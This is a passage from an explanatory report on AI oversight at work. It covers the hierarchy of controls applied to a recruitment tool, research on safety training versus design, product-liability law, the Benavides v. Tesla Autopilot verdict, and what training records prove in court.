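The literacy duty in Article 4 is not part of this order. It covers AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk, which probably include most office tools. Suppose a building firm uses a general chatbot to translate safety instructions, and a wrong translation could injure someone. The firm has to support its employees' AI literacy, but Article 9 doesn't oblige the chatbot's provider to reduce the risk by design, though other laws may. This gap is partly reasonable, because a full set of design duties would cost more than it saved for many harmless tools. It is harder to defend for high-risk systems, which are in the same position until their postponed design duties start.

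### A tool that wrongly rejects applicants

Suppose the recruitment agency's software rejects good applicants with a gap in their employment, perhaps because they were ill or raising children. Article 6(3) exempts some recruitment tools from the high-risk rules, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never a tool that profiles people. Software that scores CVs almost certainly profiles people. The table gives one possible measure at each level.

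| Level | Measure | What the recruiter must do about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The agency stops using software to assess applicants | Nothing, but she has to judge every CV herself |
| Substitution | The agency buys a simpler tool that only checks for a required licence | Nothing, but she has to judge everyone who has the licence |
| Engineering | The provider removes employment dates from the data that the software scores | Nothing, if the change works |
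| Administrative | The agency trains recruiters to look for good applicants with gaps | Notice each wrong rejection and overrule it |
| Protective equipment (nearest equivalent) | Applicants can ask for a human review | Review the CVs of those who ask |

None of these measures is perfect. Without the software, recruiters might also hold gaps against applicants. An agency that gives up an AI tool brings back any human errors the tool had prevented, whereas a factory is usually safer without a toxic chemical. The licence checker might reject foreign licences, the kind of new risk that NIOSH warns substitutes can bring. Even after the provider removes the dates, the software may infer a gap from a short list of jobs.

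The bottom row fits badly because protective equipment protects the person who wears it, while in AI oversight the person at risk is the applicant. This is also a reason to expect less from training here than in a factory, where a worker who ignores a lesson about a saw may lose his own finger.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the software wrongly rejects 200 good applicants a year and the recruiters reverse 30% of those rejections, leaving 140 applicants wrongly rejected. Training that raises the share reversed to 50% would leave 100. A design change that halves the software's wrong rejections would leave 70, and both measures together would leave 50. A better course or a weaker design change could make training the more effective of the two. But the design change also works on days when the recruiters are busy, and for recruiters who joined after the course.

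### Safety training changes behaviour more than injuries

Research on workplace safety training shows a pattern much like that in driver training, except that the effect weakens at a later step. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) examined 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. The table gives the typical effect, in standard deviations, in the better trials that compared trained workers with untrained ones.

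| Outcome | Median effect | Reviewers' verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2.52 | Insufficient (two trials) |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 0.84 | Insufficient (one trial) |
| Behaviour | 1.09 | Strong |
| Injuries, illnesses and symptoms | −0.04 | Insufficient |

In an American trial, Greene and colleagues gave computer users at a university two three-hour sessions on arranging their desks and posture. Two weeks later, the trained users knew much more (1.45 standard deviations) and worked in a healthier way (1.16), but their aches and pains had hardly changed. Two weeks may have been too short for the pain to fade.

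The effect on behaviour is much larger than any in the driving experiments, probably because the tasks differ. Half of the six trials behind this finding concerned office work, where people can adjust a chair whenever they like, whereas a driver or a radiologist has to act at a particular moment, often without a prompt. Three of the six trials also relied on workers' self-reports.

The result for health doesn't prove that training fails to prevent harm. It comes from only five trials. The negative effects came from the two office studies, in which workers reported their own symptoms, while the three trials on safety or chemical hazards found very small benefits. The training was also brief. Of the 34 courses with a known number of sessions, 23 had only one.

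More training may have a larger effect. In a German trial, student nurses who attended seven sessions on skin care over three years had clearly less skin disease than those who received only an information sheet, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Robson and colleagues recommend that employers keep training staff, but strongly suggest not relying on training alone.

### Does better design prevent more accidents?

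*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of the ranking. It reviews 100 studies, published up to July 2015, that measured injuries or something close to them. Engineering controls, especially "passive" ones that work whether or not the worker decides to use them, prevented more injuries than other approaches.

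The review reports odds ratios, in which 1 means no effect and lower numbers mean fewer injuries. The last column of the table applies them to a workforce of 1,000 in which 100 people would otherwise be injured.

| Measure | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | People with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Passive engineering controls | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.42) | 33 |
| Teaching alone | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.46) | 91 |
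| Driver training at a Swedish telephone company | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) | 63 |
| Group discussions at the same company | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77) | 56 |

The intervals for passive engineering controls and for teaching alone don't overlap, which supports the ranking. But the estimate for teaching comes from only three small or flawed studies, two about needle injuries and one about motorcyclists in Nigeria, and its interval is compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to some harm.

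The Swedish results are an important exception. Some of the company's drivers took almost eight hours of training, including practice on a skid simulator and in real traffic, and had fewer accidents over the next two years. Others met three times in small groups to discuss road safety, and did at least as well. A campaign of films, pamphlets and meetings had no clear benefit. The reviewers suspect that the discussions worked partly because the company had agreed to act on the drivers' suggestions, which would make the discussions more than training.

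Few studies compared training and design for the same hazard. In a trial in American supermarkets, the odds ratio was 0.91 for training workers to use their old box cutters and 0.51 for training combined with a safer cutter. In a Dutch hospital trial, the odds ratio was 0.45 for a one-hour talk and discussion about needle injuries and 0.72 for safer needles. None of these four results was statistically significant, so the trials provide little evidence about whether training or design works better.

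The review also covers laws, which makes it especially relevant to a training mandate. An American law that required safer needles in hospitals cut needle injuries by about a third. After a rule made training compulsory in American surface mines, permanently disabling injuries fell, but other injuries didn't follow the same pattern, so Dyreborg and colleagues don't credit the rule with the fall. A law that required education for teenagers who drive tractors on public roads had no significant effect, though that study was weak. The hazards could explain the difference between these laws, since a needle is much easier to redesign than a mine.

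### Problems with the ranking

The hierarchy is a rule of thumb, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it neatly. Surgeons who wore two pairs of gloves had far fewer punctures through to the skin, and firefighters in New York had far fewer leg burns after their department required a new protective uniform. Dyreborg and colleagues count both as engineering controls, but NIOSH lists gloves as protective equipment, at the bottom of the ranking. Whether people have to decide to use the protection each time seems to matter more than its level in the hierarchy, and a firefighter with only one uniform has no such decision to make.

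Engineering controls also fail when people can avoid them. Two health-care studies found 51% and 80% fewer needle injuries after managers removed the old devices, but injuries fell by only 22% at a Texas hospital where staff could still get the old ones. An American medical centre bought mobile lifts so that staff wouldn't have to lift patients by hand, but few staff used them and injuries didn't fall. Recruiters could easily ignore software that offers them an optional second opinion. A safeguard can also fail because it is badly designed, like the driver-monitoring camera that treated looking at a phone as looking at the road.

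The evidence for engineering controls is weaker than the headline result suggests. Only about a third of the studies in the review were of high quality, and the controlled studies provide little evidence on whether the benefits last. In studies that tracked injuries over time, the odds ratio was 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones, so passive controls showed no advantage.

The best measure in principle may not be available. NIOSH notes that some hazards, such as shift work, are difficult or impossible to eliminate. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, tells employers in *Hazard Prevention and Control* to choose the most feasible, effective and permanent controls. This matters for AI because overseers are expected by law to catch the errors that remain after the provider has improved the design. For those errors, the alternative to a trained overseer may be an untrained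 one or none.

### Weaker than design, but not useless

People who cite the hierarchy of controls argue that training usually prevents less harm than a good design change. The evidence on workplace accidents supports this fairly well, although most of it compares different hazards. It supports the claim less directly for AI, because nobody has run similar comparisons for tools that rank applicants or read scans.

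Training reliably changes what workers do, and the Swedish drivers had fewer accidents after training alone, so the evidence doesn't support the other claim, that training achieves nothing. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that training plays an essential role but isn't effective without other measures. This conclusion fits most of their studies but is too strong for the Swedish one.

Training and design also depend on each other. In both successful needle studies, managers trained staff before removing the old devices, and NIOSH tells employers to train workers to use whatever controls they install. Design can add to the gains from training, as the accuracy cues did for doctors who had already taken an AI course. Training can also lead to better design. A recruiter who has learned to look for good applicants with gaps in their résumés may notice that the software keeps rejecting them and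 report it, and the provider can then fix the fault for every agency that uses the tool.

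## Who is liable when a trained or warned operator fails?

Training and warnings leave records, such as a signed attendance list or a click on "accept". After an accident, these records are evidence that the operator knew of the danger. An employer or manufacturer can therefore gain legal protection from training or a warning that does little to protect the people at risk.

In American and European product law, a warning generally doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have made its product safer. The law on people who oversee AI at work is much less settled, and a training record can help or harm either the employer or the employee.

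### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

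Public bodies can benefit in the same way. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits Elish's argument. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber's training made it hard for her to claim that she didn't know her job, but Uber had also made that job harder and supervised it poorly. Her case is still a poor example of blame without control, because she chose to stream a television show while driving.

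One reply to Elish is that clear responsibility gives operators a reason to take care. Some evidence supports this. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors on a simulated flying task if they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. But in an earlier experiment, telling professional pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

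Holding an operator responsible probably helps most with choices, such as looking at her phone. It can do less about a lapse late in a long, uneventful watch, because she doesn't choose to lapse.

### When a safer design was possible

American courts once gave warnings more weight. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the American Law Institute's summary of the law, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning. If following the warning made the product safe to use, the product was not defective.

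The institute reversed this in 1998, in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 2, comment l, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment's reasons are that a warning may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow it. Training can fail at similar points. One of the comment's examples is a worker who slips while jumping onto a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck had a sign warning him to keep his feet away, but a sign can't stop someone from slipping, and a guard might have protected him.

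The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule the same year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tyre warned against it, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the jury had evidence of a safer design.

Comment l has limits. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough. The comment also doesn't bind courts unless their state adopts it. Florida, where the *Benavides* case arose, still lets juries ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect.

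### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, but the preamble says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The preamble's example of such misuse is a machine operator's loss of concentration, which is also the most predictable failure of people who monitor automation.

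A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but if somebody else was partly at fault, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. Suppose that defective software misses a bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient suffers brain damage. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by proving that the radiologist had taken a training course. It may try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, and the training records could matter to that claim.

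The directive also helps claimants prove their case. Bauer (2026) explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that courts can order disclosure, and may presume a defect or its causal role where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property and data. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, she can't use the directive to claim for discrimination or lost wages alone, so she must rely on other laws.

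### The crash in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how an American court and jury treated a driver who knew his duty and a manufacturer that had warned him. The fullest pretrial account of the evidence is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear.

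On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. About a minute before he crashed, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

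McGee admitted straight away that he hadn't been looking. He also accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

### What the driver knew

McGee testified that he knew the car wasn't self-driving, that he had to stay in control, and that he, not the car, was responsible for reacting to a stop sign. He also knew the car couldn't stop in every situation. Yet he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car.

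Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because Florida law requires no warning about a danger the user already knows. Bloom replied that knowing he had to pay attention was different from knowing that the car might not save him if he didn't. Many AutonoDrive drivers in Singer and Jenness's experiment had a mix of beliefs similar to McGee's. Similarly, a record that someone attended a course on her responsibilities would show that she knew her role, but not that she knew which errors the system would miss.

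McGee had received no formal training and had never read the manual. Tesla warned in the manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. But Tesla let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for. McGee testified that even if he had read the warnings, he would probably still have expected the car to stop.

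The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2016 that the car's radar would detect any dense object in its path, even an alien spaceship. Bloom considered such claims relevant to whether an ordinary consumer would find the danger obvious, even though there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims.

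Tesla's own records were also damaging. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip, it had already locked him out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Tesla did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought Tesla should have explained each lockout to the driver and disabled Autosteer for a week after three of them.

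### Which claims reached the jury?

Bloom let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective. The plaintiffs' experts criticised Tesla for letting drivers use it on unsuitable roads and for monitoring attention only through the steering wheel. Tesla pointed out that the same experts admitted McGee might have picked up his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign.

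Bloom also let the jury consider whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. She thought the on-screen messages were more like instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning injury or death. The manual did mention those risks, and its warnings appeared clear. In Florida, a user who hasn't read a warning usually can't challenge its wording. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the electronic manual hard to reach, and Bloom thought a jury should consider that.

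She dismissed two other claims. The plaintiffs had no evidence that this particular car differed from Tesla's design, and as bystanders they hadn't relied on anything Tesla had said.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts that Tesla must pay:

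| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$242.6 million** |

The jury's division of fault reduced the compensation awarded against Tesla but not the punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. For example, the jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla's 33% share is $23.1 million. Punitive damages make up 82% of the total awarded against Tesla.

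Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash by overriding the car's safety features. It also argued that this kind of liability would discourage manufacturers from offering safety features that may embolden a few reckless drivers but protect many others. Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

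Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the compensation Tesla owes, that cut would reduce the total to about $170 million. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products. Both sides have obvious interests, and one lawsuit can't settle whether liability makes cars safer overall.

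On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No decision on the appeal had been reported by then.

### How much does one verdict establish?

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly liable even when the driver admits that he knew his duty and wasn't looking. One verdict can't establish that Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents, because that would take statistics on many cars. The 33% is the jury's judgement of the manufacturer's fair share of the fault, and another jury might have chosen 10% or 60% on the same evidence.

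The verdict also doesn't show whether training would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' expert on training and warnings, Mary Cummings, argued that McGee would have been more careful if he had known the car's limits. But she had no scientific study showing that Tesla's messages or the name "Autopilot" confused drivers, and McGee's testimony about the manual suggests that reading it would have changed little.

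Other juries needn't follow the one in *Benavides*. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, but the people hurt in those crashes were inside the Teslas. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first such case with a victim outside the car. Jurors may find it easier to blame a manufacturer when the victim had no part in choosing or using its product.

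### What do training records prove at work?

Suppose a radiologist takes her hospital's training course but later accepts an AI tool's wrong "no bleed" result, and the patient sues the hospital. The lawsuit might involve several kinds of records.

| Record | Whom it could help | Whom it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance list | The hospital, by showing that it offered training | The radiologist, by showing that she had heard about such errors |
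| Test results | Both, if she passed a realistic test | The hospital, if she failed and it let her carry on |
| Log of errors she missed earlier | The patient, by showing that the hospital could have known | The hospital, if it did nothing |
| Log of her workload and overrides | The radiologist, by showing that she had no time to check | The hospital, if it set the pace |

An attendance list is the weakest evidence that an overseer was competent. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calls proof that an organisation assigned and trained an overseer a poor proxy for that person's ability to oversee. Detailed records are better evidence, but they can also embarrass whoever keeps them, as Tesla's record of McGee's lockouts did. That risk is a bad reason for an employer to keep only the attendance list, since detailed records could help it catch the next error before a patient is harmed.

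In *Allay v Gehlen* (2021), a British case unrelated to AI, training its staff in equality did not protect an employer from liability for racial harassment. British law lets an employer escape liability for such harassment if it took all reasonable steps to prevent it, and the employer pointed to its training. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that the training had gone stale. The harasser had taken it well over a year earlier, and managers who knew of his remarks had not acted. A court that took the same view of AI oversight would ask whether staff still remembered their training and what the hospital did when it saw them making mistakes.

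### The employer's duties and the employee's position

In many countries, an employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. Proving that the radiologist was at fault may therefore not free the hospital from paying, and may instead establish the carelessness that makes the hospital liable.

The details differ between countries. Under one provision of Germany's Civil Code, an employer can avoid liability for an employee's act by proving that it selected and supervised the employee with due care, and training records could support that defence. But a patient with a treatment contract can usually sue the hospital under the contract instead, where this defence isn't available. The hospital can also be at fault itself if it gave the employee too many scans to read, however good its training was.

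The AI Act adds duties for employers but gives injured people no right to claim damages under it. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Injured people therefore depend mostly on product liability and national law. Under a new sentence in Article 4, employers need not guarantee anyone's level of AI literacy, but that sentence doesn't define the standard of care a court should expect of a hospital.

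Training can leave an employee worse off. Under German case law, an employee owes her employer nothing for damage from slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually the full amount for gross negligence. If a hospital's training covered exactly the error that an employee missed when checking a scan, the hospital could argue that her negligence was more serious. She could answer that she had 15 seconds per scan, and her case would be stronger if she had already complained about this in writing. Even if she never pays damages, she may also face dismissal or professional discipline.

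Courts have not yet settled most of these questions for AI. They can't apply Article 26(2) to overseers of high-risk systems before December 2027, and the new product-liability rules won't cover products already on the market. Courts will have to decide how specific a course must be before it counts against an employee. If she was told in a two-hour introduction that AI makes mistakes, that is weak evidence that she knew the tool she used misses small bleeds, but her employer's lawyer will probably present it as proof.
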